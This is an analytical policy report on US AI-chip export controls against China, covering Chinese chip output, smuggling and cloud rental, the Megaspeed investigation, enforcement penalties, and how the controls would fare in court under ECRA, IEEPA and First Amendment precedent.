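| | Chips made in 2026 | Performance per chip, H100 = 1 | Total in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
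| Huawei | 1.5 million | About 0.5 | About 0.75 million |
| Nvidia | About 6 million | About 3.5 | About 21 million |

With these rounded inputs, Nvidia makes 28 times as much computing power as Huawei; Somala and Bye estimate roughly 25 times. Both companies' totals are too high, because they treat every chip as the company's best. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, reached almost the same ratio from different assumptions. It projected that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026, it would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year and 2 percent in 2027.

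Forecasts for single chips vary more. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that China's best AI chip had 20 percent of the processing power of the best American one, and that the companies' published plans implied 4 percent by the end of 2027, a 25-fold gap. David Feith of the Hudson Institute puts the present gap at five to eight times and thinks it could reach 17 times by 2027. Both forecasts show the gap widening, but a forecast based on product plans can be wrong if the plans change, and Huawei has since brought some of its launches forward.

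Chinese companies besides Huawei also sell AI chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that at least nine Chinese companies have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips each. Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 units of a chip said to be comparable to the H20. In raw computing power, 100,000 H20s equal about 15,000 H100s, so these companies add less capacity than their unit counts suggest, though such chips are more useful for running models than for training them.

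Three things hold production back. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC does. Its yield, meaning the share of chips on a wafer that work, also suffers from the extra steps of multi-patterning. A common approximation is

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area).

For a die of 6 square centimeters, a factory with 0.1 defects per square centimeter gets 55 percent working chips, while one with 0.3 gets 17 percent. (These defect rates are illustrative; SMIC does not publish its own.) Huawei's plan to make up for weak transistors with bigger chips therefore wastes more silicon than it would at TSMC. The third limit is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. A processor cannot be sold as an AI chip without this memory, so whichever is scarcer limits output.

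Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Huawei plans to raise performance sevenfold over two generations and to link 8,192 chips into a single system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. It also plans to stack layers of logic, but does not plan to do this in its AI chips until 2030, about two years after Nvidia is expected to. Chinese EUV machines will probably not be ready for production before 2030.

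### Smuggled, licensed and rented chips

Smuggled chips are the least certain part of China's supply. The Department of Justice (2026) said in November that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations since January 2025 with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Fortune puts one case, connected with the server maker Super Micro, at $2.5 billion. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that would be about 62,000 chips. But charges are allegations, and nobody knows what fraction of the trade investigators have found, so court cases give only a rough idea of its scale.

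Licensed chips have added little so far, because Beijing let in only a small part of the 879,000 that BIS approved.

Renting computing power from foreign clouds has mattered more. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a report in the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese companies have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in foreign clouds in 2026, and that this would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's output for the year. It is also consistent with the Institute for Progress's estimate that renting supplies 23 percent of China's computing power, which would put the national total at about 4.3 million H100 equivalents. If the United States has seven times as much, its total is about 30 million, which is plausible given that Nvidia alone makes around 20 million a year. The forecast for 2027 predates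 the November rule on renting.

### How far behind Chinese models are

On November 12, 2026, a group of senators wrote to the Commerce Department about gaps in the controls. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), they cited estimates that China's best AI trails America's by six to nine months. Wang gave the same range on the same day. Ahmed writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the gap may reach nine months, and Parekh says it has grown from three to six months.

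Kyle Chan testified to the House committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese models lagged by "several months or more" across benchmarks in mathematics, coding and long tasks. In August, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated the two sides' AI models at parity, but rated America and its allies dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. The parity rating compares competitiveness across the whole market, where price and open weights count as well as top scores, so it does not flatly contradict the other judgments.

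Estimates of the lag in months usually come from comparing the dates when American and Chinese models first reached the same benchmark score. If an American model reached it in January and a Chinese one in August, the lag is seven months. The method covers only released models, so it misses those that companies keep for internal use. It can also overrate a model trained on another model's answers, since such a model may do better on familiar tests than on new work. Six to nine months is a reasonable summary, but it is too imprecise to show whether the gap changed by a month or two after a particular rule.

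The United States leads China by about 20 months in computing power but by less than half that in models. *Why America Wins* attributes part of the difference to how each country divides its chips. By its figures, OpenAI has 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1 percent, so no American company has close to the full national advantage. A country that pooled its chips in one project could catch up with a rival that had more chips but did not pool them. Published research and distillation narrow the model gap further.

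RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run. A determined company can gather enough chips to train one good model, but that leaves it and other companies with fewer chips for experiments and customers. On this view, a strong Chinese model is weak evidence that the controls have failed, and a better test is how many developers can train such models and how many people they can serve. The argument is sensible, but it makes it harder to show that the controls have failed, so its supporters should say in advance what shortage they expect.

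Chinese developers have complained of a chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Chan, however, names both money and chips as constraints. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Some of the difference in computing power would therefore exist even without the controls. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that industry constraints, together with Beijing's own priorities, have led Chinese developers to compete on things other than frontier capability.

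### How investigators find diverted chips

Most known cases began with paperwork or a tip. Commerce monitors trade for suspicious purchases, asks sellers for their records and sends agents to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. Sellers can also check, and Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. Singapore's fraud case started with an anonymous tip, and its government said that no other country had asked it to investigate.

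These methods work one buyer at a time. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues that enforcers cannot effectively track large numbers of AI chips, and the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has struggled to inspect even licensed users in China.

Congress gave BIS an extra $44 million for enforcement in fiscal year 2026, and BIS started hiring agents and overseas officers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double the enforcement team. The firm also describes high staff turnover and slower licensing in the first 18 months of the second Trump administration. BIS added 143 organizations to the Entity List in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

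The largest recent penalties went to established companies:

| Company | Penalty | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence Design Systems, July 2025 | $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures | Supplied chip-design tools to an alias of a listed Chinese military university |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | About $252 million | Reexported chipmaking equipment from South Korea without licenses |
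| Bosch, June 2026 | About $36 million | Supplied German-made sensors and software for Huawei |

Applied Materials moved some assembly to South Korea after BIS listed a customer. Its staff decided that the machines now counted as foreign, using a test that exists in customs law but not in the EAR. BIS fined the company twice the value of the sales, the legal maximum. Bosch's case involved the foreign direct product rule of 2020. BIS said Bosch's small US compliance team lacked the expertise to handle the rule. Bosch reported itself, and prosecutors declined to pursue it.

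None of the three cases involved smuggled AI chips. They show that BIS can punish a company with a compliance department, assets to seize and a reputation to protect, but a shell company has none of these, so prosecutors have to find the people behind it.

The Department of Justice also said that Commerce had raised monetary penalties eighteenfold compared with the Biden administration. That is hard to reconcile with BIS's largest penalty ever, the $300 million it imposed in 2023 on the disk-drive maker Seagate for sales to Huawei. The three penalties above total less than one and a half times that amount. The ratio may be based on a narrower count that the statement does not give.

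### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, became one of Southeast Asia's largest buyers of Nvidia hardware within a few years. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*, drawing on the *New York Times*, puts its purchases at about $2 billion. In late 2024, BIS inspectors reportedly found Nvidia servers still sealed in their crates at its data center in Malaysia. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that compared the company's imports with its known data centers and could not account for all the chips.

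Investigators are asking whether Megaspeed sent chips to China, and whether the company was Chinese in practice, in which case it would have needed licenses for its own data centers outside China. Renting chips to Chinese customers was generally lawful before November 2026, so a large Chinese clientele would not by itself prove a violation. Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and lawful.

Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company together with Singaporean officials. The Department of Justice then took the lead. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce paused its inquiry at Justice's request. Rhodium Group cites reports that the pause followed contact from Nvidia's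 general counsel. House Democrats have asked Commerce for the documents. In their joint statement, the two departments accuse neither Nvidia nor any official of wrongdoing, and as of November 11, no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported.

Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offenses related to suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. Investigations of the company and six other people continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

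BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List on November 23, 2026. American companies now need a license to sell technology to Megaspeed (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*). BIS had to name the companies one by one because it had suspended the Affiliates Rule.

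The listing came about two years after the investigation began and 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. During those 17 months, the only known bar on new sales to the company was Nvidia's own decision. The case against Megaspeed is still unresolved.

### Checking where the chips are

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to give BIS better information, and members of the House proposed a companion bill. As introduced, it would require export-controlled chips to have location verification within 180 days of enactment. Sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. The bill would also require officials to study further safeguards.

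The simplest check is the ping-time test that BIS suggested in the Diffusion Rule. It can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometers away. If a chip stopped responding, inspectors would have a reason to visit. Knowing where to look matters a great deal because there are only a few dozen inspectors for half a million chips abroad.

Location checks would not prevent renting, because the chips are in Malaysia and only the user is in China. They could also hurt sales, since foreign buyers may distrust hardware that reports to a foreign government. Beijing raised its security complaint about the H20 soon after American lawmakers proposed tracking. A system that measures only distance would be much less intrusive than one that could switch a chip off, so the two proposals deserve separate arguments.

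### What supporters can show

Supporters of the controls think computing power is the binding limit on AI. CNAS, a Washington research institute, argued in 2025 that efficient models such as DeepSeek's have not changed this, because whoever has more chips can run more of the experiments that make models efficient. Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026), compared selling China the best AI chips to selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race.

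The figures support the claim that computing power is scarce in China and suggest that looser controls would relieve the shortage. The Institute for Progress estimated that Blackwell chips have only a 1.5-fold advantage over the H200 generation in training clusters, so a Chinese laboratory allowed to buy H200s could match an American supercomputer for about 50 percent more money, a modest extra cost with subsidies.

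A sevenfold advantage in computing power has produced a lead of months, which does not support the idea that computing power alone determines how the models rank.

The value of such a lead depends on how AI develops. Rhodium Group describes the dispute as one about AI systems that build their own successors. If such systems are close and would give the leader a decisive advantage, a delay of a few months at the right moment could matter enormously. It could also let American companies slow down for safety without being overtaken. If the effects arrive gradually, the same delay matters much less and the lost sales matter more.

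Rhodium Group also modeled what policy could still change. The table gives American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese firms could use:

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement, no H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The model projects that strict controls will make a large difference in 2027, but that by 2030 Chinese production will matter about as much as American policy. In its projections for 2030, strict controls with fast Chinese growth lead to the same ratio as loose controls with slow growth. The supporters' case therefore depends on Chinese production growing slowly. Somala and Bye's forecast for Huawei is closer to the slow path.

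### What critics can show

The main objection to the controls is that they pushed Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers, which Beijing's spending had failed to do. CSIS reports that the government spent an estimated $150 billion from 2014 on, yet Chinese companies kept buying better foreign products. Then the controls made foreign supply unreliable. Chinese firms' share of their home market for chipmaking equipment was 10 to 15 percent before the controls tightened, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* agrees that the controls bought time but argues that they also created a separate Chinese ecosystem free of Western influence.

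CSIS also cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that domestic chips will take 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026. Domestic chips can gain share when foreign sales fall, so reaching 50 percent would not necessarily mean that China is close to independence. For example, if Chinese companies buy 30,000 domestic chips and 70,000 foreign ones, and foreign sales then fall to 30,000, the domestic share rises from 30 to 50 percent with no increase in domestic sales. Both American controls and Beijing's limits on the H200 have reduced foreign sales.

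China's chip output has also grown. The Council on Foreign Relations put the highest public estimate of Huawei's 2025 production at about 400,000 chips, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is nearly four times that, though the two may count chips differently. The critics are therefore right that substitution is happening, and probably right that the controls sped it up. But domestic chipmakers, despite holding half of China's market, produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, and the gains in domestic chipmaking equipment seem to come mostly from older production lines. McGuire says that a factory using only Chinese tools could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometer chips, a technology from 2004.

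The controls have cost American firms revenue, but unevenly. Nvidia lost most of its Chinese business but grew so fast elsewhere that a shortage of research money is not a serious worry. Toolmakers are more exposed. The three largest American ones sold over $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024, and major toolmakers get about 40 percent of their revenue there. In some cases, the United States gave up revenue and China still got machines from foreign suppliers. McGuire cites a congressional finding that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to Chinese companies that American suppliers were barred from selling to, while their total sales to China rose by half.

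That finding is also relevant to the complaint about alliances. The attempt to close the gap through the MATCH Act has angered the Dutch government, but leaving the gap open allowed sales to triple.

Both sides of the debate tend to understate the problem of stockpiling. China bought 15 to 20 of ASML's immersion machines a year in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it bought 90, or 70 percent of those ASML sold. Some of the increase was ordinary growth, but slow negotiations over tool controls also gave Chinese factories two years to order early.

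### China without the controls

All of these arguments depend on how China would have done if it could have bought any chips it wanted after 2022, which nobody can observe. Simple before-and-after comparisons do not help much, because ChatGPT appeared within two months of the first rule and demand for AI chips then rose sharply everywhere. American companies invested far more than Chinese companies could have afforded even without the controls, so some unknown part of the sevenfold gap is due to the difference in spending.

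The controls also changed over time. Chinese companies could lawfully buy the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and could rent almost any chip until November 2026. A model released in China in 2026 may owe its quality to chips bought under several sets of rules. People who call the controls a failure because of that model are partly judging restrictions that did not exist when the chips were bought. The gap between US and Chinese models is also hard to credit to the controls, because it developed partly in years when chips were still getting through.

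Comparing older and advanced chips within China is more informative, because the government has subsidized both. Chinese factories could mostly buy the tools they wanted for older chips, and China's capacity to make them grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025. It is now about half the global total. Factories could not buy the tools they wanted for advanced logic chips, and production at scale has stuck at 7 nanometers. McGuire reports that Chinese chipmakers were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and are now three behind. Advanced chips are harder to make even without controls, so the controls may not explain the whole difference. But CSIS, which thinks the controls are backfiring, agrees that they have kept China from getting past 7 nanometers in the near term. The claim that tool controls have limited China's most advanced chips is therefore the best supported.

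The controls have very likely reduced the computing power of Chinese AI companies, although the size of the reduction is unknown. They have not kept Chinese models a year or more behind American ones, and this is true whatever China would have done without the controls. They have encouraged China to replace foreign chips with domestic ones, but China has had a national plan to do so since 2014, so nobody can tell by how many years the controls sped this up. Claims that the controls have slowed the Chinese military, or that more sales would have kept China dependent on Nvidia, go well beyond the public evidence.

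If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the newest controls contributed, because there will be at least four possible causes. In November 2026, BIS restricted renting and listed Megaspeed. As Parekh notes, American AI companies moved in the same month to stop Chinese developers from training on their models' outputs. Nvidia also halted its H200 shipments.

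## Whether the controls would survive in court

No court appears to have decided whether BIS may control AI chips, rented computing power or access to a hosted AI model. Exporters rarely sue because they will need more licenses from BIS, and Congress has blocked the usual way of suing an agency. The best guides are older cases on the Entity List, encryption software and sanctions, together with the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against President Trump's emergency tariffs.

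### What a plaintiff cannot argue

ECRA exempts actions taken under it from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) (50 U.S.C. § 4821), so a company usually cannot challenge a BIS rule on the ground that the agency ignored evidence, explained itself badly or skipped public comment.

In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi sued the Defense Department under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) for naming it a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The department's evidence included Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder. The APA allowed a federal judge to review whether that evidence was sufficient. He found that it probably wasn't and blocked the designation, and the department dropped it two months later. Xiaomi could not have used the same argument against being put on the Entity List, because ECRA exempts those decisions from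 APA review.

In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, called the earlier export-control law's exemption from the APA unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it. The APA already lets agencies skip public comment on military and foreign affairs matters. Congress kept the exemption when it wrote ECRA.

The Bureau of Industry and Security still anticipates in its regulations that some cases will reach a judge. Its *Judicial review of agency action* lets the government show classified evidence to the judge alone, so a challenger may lose because of documents it never sees.

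### What a plaintiff can still argue

A plaintiff can still claim that BIS acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Congress gave it, or that it violated the Constitution.

The leading ultra vires case on the Entity List is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. Commerce listed it in 2020 for using forced labor, which the company denies. Changji pointed out that ECRA directs Commerce to list foreign threats "pursuant to the policy" in one paragraph, which mentions weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure. Human rights appear in a different paragraph.

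As an ordinary reading of a statute, this was a respectable argument. But the court applied a much harder test, under which Changji had to show that

- Congress had barred court review only by implication, not expressly;
- the company had no other way to get its claim reviewed;
- Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute.

ECRA's exemption from the APA is express, so the first condition, taken literally, might defeat every such suit. But the court decided the case on the last condition. It found nothing in ECRA that forbids listing human-rights abusers, and it thought the clause allowing "any other action as is necessary" was broad enough to permit such listings. The court noted that an ultra vires claim is "essentially a Hail Mary pass," and it gave the government extra deference because the case involved foreign policy.

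Eleven days earlier the D.C. Circuit (2022) had rejected a similar claim by FedEx, which argued that Commerce could not hold it strictly liable for aiding a violation, that is, liable even if it did not know that a package broke the rules. The court sided with Commerce based on the statute's text, its own precedents and the deference it owes on national security. In 2025 the Supreme Court described ultra vires review in similarly narrow terms in a case about nuclear waste, so the test is unlikely to get easier for challengers to meet.

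Other courts have been no more receptive to challenges. In *United States v. Mandel* (1990), the Ninth Circuit refused to let exporters facing criminal charges contest Commerce's decision to put their equipment on the control list. It reasoned that judges had no standard for deciding which goods would help a foreign military. In 2021 the same court held that ECRA barred a group of states from using the APA to challenge Commerce's rule on computer files for 3D-printed guns.

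These cases make the chip thresholds very hard to challenge in court. A chipmaker that thinks 4,800 is the wrong limit for total processing performance has a policy complaint, which ECRA leaves to BIS and Congress. A claim that a rule fails to serve "all of the objectives" in ECRA's policy section would probably fail too, because a court would leave the government to balance those competing aims.

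The exemption does not block constitutional claims, because courts do not read a statute as barring them unless Congress has made that very clear. In 2014, a Chinese-owned company that the President had ordered to sell its wind farm projects in Oregon won the right to see the unclassified evidence against it. That company owned property in the United States, but a foreign company with no property or presence in the country has few constitutional rights to assert, so American exporters and customers make better plaintiffs.

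### What the Supreme Court decided about tariffs

In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner. He relied on the statute's words "regulate" and "importation." In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court Justices held that those words do not authorize tariffs.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that IEEPA lists many specific powers but never mentions tariffs or duties. He added that the government could not name any other statute in which the power to "regulate" includes the power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, regulates securities trading but cannot tax it. Roberts also reasoned that IEEPA applies "regulate" to exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the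 statute unconstitutional.

The decision matters for export controls mainly because of how the Justices described the powers that IEEPA does give. Roberts wrote that the statute's nine verbs, including "block" and "prohibit," authorize different ways of sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce. The Supreme Court's three liberal Justices, in an opinion by Elena Kagan, counted the combinations. Nine verbs and 11 kinds of transaction give

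9 × 11 = 99

possible actions, and apart from the disputed one, none of them raises revenue. They all restrict or control something. To "prohibit" an "exportation" is one of the 98 that remain.

The dissenters did not doubt the power to ban trade either. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports, "like quotas and embargoes" (quoted in Education Week, 2026). Justices on both sides therefore treated embargoes as an ordinary use of emergency power, although the majority declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

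A ban on exporting AI chips would survive under this reasoning. IEEPA explicitly authorizes the President to prohibit exports, and ECRA, which the case did not involve, requires the President to "control" them. The decision is an obstacle only to using IEEPA to charge for exports, which may be why the administration used a different statute for its 25 percent tariff on chips bound for China.

The Court also ordered the dismissal of the suit that gave the case its name, because the two small businesses that brought it had filed in the wrong court. Suits over tariffs belong exclusively in the Court of International Trade (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An importer would therefore have to contest the chip tariff there, while a company objecting to a license requirement would go to an ordinary district court.

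### The split over major questions

Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive branch a power of great economic or political importance. Vague words are not enough. The Justices split evenly over whether the doctrine applied to the tariffs:

| Justices | Were the tariffs lawful? | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, and IEEPA is not clear enough |
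| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because an ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It should not apply to foreign affairs statutes like this one |

Roberts and two other justices rejected the exceptions the government had requested for emergencies and foreign affairs. This helps anyone who challenges a new kind of export control, but only somewhat, because Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the power to impose peacetime tariffs to Congress alone. He left open "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs," and he accepted that Congress may mean to give the President wide authority over national security.

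A challenger could reply that exports are no different. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce in the same section as the power to tax, and it doesn't mention a presidential power to stop an American from selling a computer abroad. The government would answer that keeping military technology from rivals is closely tied to the President's own powers over defense and diplomacy. The government has the stronger argument for chips that could go into Chinese supercomputers, but it would have more difficulty justifying a control that kept a lawyer in Toronto from using an AI model for help with a contract.

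A challenger relying on the major questions doctrine would also have trouble getting five votes. Only three Justices applied it to the tariffs, and one of them, Amy Coney Barrett, described it as a way of finding a statute's most natural meaning, whereas Neil Gorsuch treats it as a stricter demand for clear words. The challenger would probably need Elena Kagan and the Justices who joined her, who dislike the doctrine but read IEEPA narrowly without it. It would therefore be better to argue that the statute's words do not fit the control than that the control is very important.

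Roberts listed some signs of a major question that lower courts may look for: a power that no President had claimed before, great breadth, and large economic stakes. Controls on listed chips show only the large economic stakes, because the United States has restricted exports of computers and chipmaking equipment since the Cold War. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was the first of its kind, covered every foreign person, and cited a power that Commerce had apparently never used. But its economic stakes were small by the Court's standards. The government had said that the tariffs would cut the federal deficit by $4 trillion, while the order kept two products off the market for 18 days. A permanent rule covering every advanced model would look much more like a major question.

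The D.C. Circuit relied on ECRA's "any other action as is necessary" clause in Changji's case. In the tariff decision, the majority distinguished an earlier case on import fees partly because the statute there let the President take such action "as he deems necessary," language that IEEPA lacks. ECRA's clause is similar, which helps BIS, though it does not leave necessity to the government's own judgment. But Justices who are wary of reading great powers into vague words would be reluctant to find a new one in a catch-all clause at the end of a list. BIS could more safely rely on the clause to add a reason for listing companies than to control the use of AI worldwide.

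### Deference after *Loper Bright*

For 40 years courts accepted a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still give an agency discretion within limits.

Moloney (2025) worries about the effect of *Loper Bright* on BIS because the agency relies heavily on broad terms such as "national security" when it adds companies to the Entity List. The concern is reasonable, but in most suits against BIS the courts never reached the *Chevron* question. In Changji's case, the D.C. Circuit said that ultra vires review is more favorable to the agency than *Chevron* was, and it based its extra deference on foreign affairs on separate precedents. Neither the review standard nor that deference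 depends on the rule that the Supreme Court abolished in *Loper Bright*.

*Loper Bright* should matter more when the government acts against a company. A judge in a criminal export case can interpret ECRA without deferring to BIS, and courts traditionally read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor. A company that BIS fines also gets a formal hearing and probably a fuller review in court. Violating a rule and then contesting the penalty may therefore be the best way to get an independent ruling on what ECRA means, but few companies that sell AI chips would risk it, because fines can reach twice the value of a transaction.

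Many disputes concern the wording of BIS's regulations rather than the statute, and *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) governs those. Under *Kisor*, a court may defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only if the rule is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is carefully considered and does not take people by surprise. BIS would have trouble meeting that standard if it claimed that answering a prompt "releases" technology, because it spent 17 years telling companies that online services were not exports.

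A court might never reach the question, however. In Changji's case, the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency acts ultra vires when it violates only its own regulations. Much of the case against the Anthropic order concerns BIS's regulations and its past statements about them. War on the Rocks quotes Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued, as claiming that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest." A future plaintiff would need to prove a claim like that, and proving that BIS misapplied a definition in the EAR might not be enough.

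The best statutory argument against the order is that Commerce skipped ECRA's public process for identifying emerging technologies. The requirement to use that process comes fairly close to a clear and mandatory limit. The government would answer that the order also cited the rule on foreign military intelligence, and that one valid basis is enough. ECRA's definition of "export" would help a plaintiff less. It mentions the "release or transfer" of technology to a foreign person in the United States, but introduces its examples with "includes," so it does not clearly exclude anything.

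### IEEPA as a fallback, and the TikTok cases

If a court decided that ECRA does not cover remote access, the government could turn to IEEPA's power over the "use" of property. Under a suitable declared emergency, it could try to restrict even a Chinese company's use of rented chips in Texas, but it would lose ECRA's exemption from the APA.

For AI models, the larger obstacle is the Berman Amendment, IEEPA's exemption for information and informational materials. The most useful cases on it date from 2020. That August, President Trump used IEEPA against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok and messaging app WeChat, and Commerce then barred American app stores from offering them.

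Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, blocked the ban on TikTok downloads in September 2020. IEEPA's Berman amendment bars the President from regulating, "directly or indirectly," materials such as the videos, photographs and news that TikTok's users exchange. The government argued that it was regulating a company's business dealings rather than the videos. Nichols replied that the purpose and effect of the ban were to stop Americans from sharing material on the app. In October a federal judge in Pennsylvania reached the same result in a suit by people who made their living from TikTok videos. In December Nichols blocked the remaining restrictions, this time also citing the APA because Commerce had not properly considered less drastic measures.

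A magistrate judge in San Francisco blocked the WeChat ban on First Amendment grounds. Many Chinese-speaking Americans had no real substitute for the app, and the government had shown little evidence that only a complete ban would protect national security. President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021, before any appeals court ruled, so these decisions do not bind other judges.

The reasoning in the TikTok cases fits a hosted model fairly well. An order against foreign access to Fable restricts a service, but in effect it stops people from exchanging text with the model. The main difference is that TikTok's videos already existed. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable notes that the Treasury's sanctions rules exempt only preexisting informational materials, and a model's answer does not exist until somebody asks for it. The government could rely heavily on that distinction. But the distinction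 is in the Treasury's regulations and not in the statute, so after *Loper Bright* a judge could reject it.

Model weights do exist before the transfer, but nobody watches or reads them, which supports the government's argument that they are not informational materials.

IEEPA is therefore a good fallback for restricting chip rentals, since computing time is hardly a publication, but a poor one for restricting the use of models.

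### Code, gun files and model weights

The First Amendment would matter most if the government tried to control the publication of weights or the public's use of a model. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a license to put it on the internet.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held by two votes to one that source code is a way for programmers to express ideas. It struck down the export license requirement as a *prior restraint*, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no real supervision by the courts. The full Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew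 the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and this decision still stands. But the court added that the government may regulate what code does if the regulation passes intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden much more speech than necessary. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules passed this test. In 1996, a judge in Washington, D.C., had upheld a license requirement for exporting a disk of encryption code.

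EFF, a digital-rights group that challenged the encryption rules, says these cases established that "code is speech" and argues that limits on access to language models threaten free expression in the same way. The Sixth Circuit did hold that source code is protected speech, but EFF's summary leaves out the court's point about function.

Later cases on 3D-printed guns have favored regulation. In 2013 the State Department made a Texas company, Defense Distributed, take down files for printing a pistol. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2016 to suspend that control during the company's lawsuit, because a file posted even briefly can spread abroad permanently. Since 2020 BIS has required licenses for posting certain gun files online, one of the few exceptions to its rule that published material is outside the EAR. In February 2026, in a case over a New Jersey restriction, the Third Circuit held that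 purely functional code with no expressive purpose has no First Amendment protection. Whether a particular file is protected depends on the facts.

Weights are probably closer to the gun file than to Bernstein's program. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas a training process produces weights that even specialists can only partly interpret. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A challenger could answer that developers make many choices about how a model should express itself, and that researchers publish weights so that others can study them. A court would have to examine such facts.

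Even so, Mark and Scher consider limits on open release or on access through an online interface to be prior restraints. Users' rights are a separate question from the legal status of the weights. An American who asks a model a question is looking for information, and the Constitution protects the right to receive it. A foreign student in Boston also has First Amendment rights, but foreigners abroad generally do not, so a control that affected only users in China would be much easier to defend.

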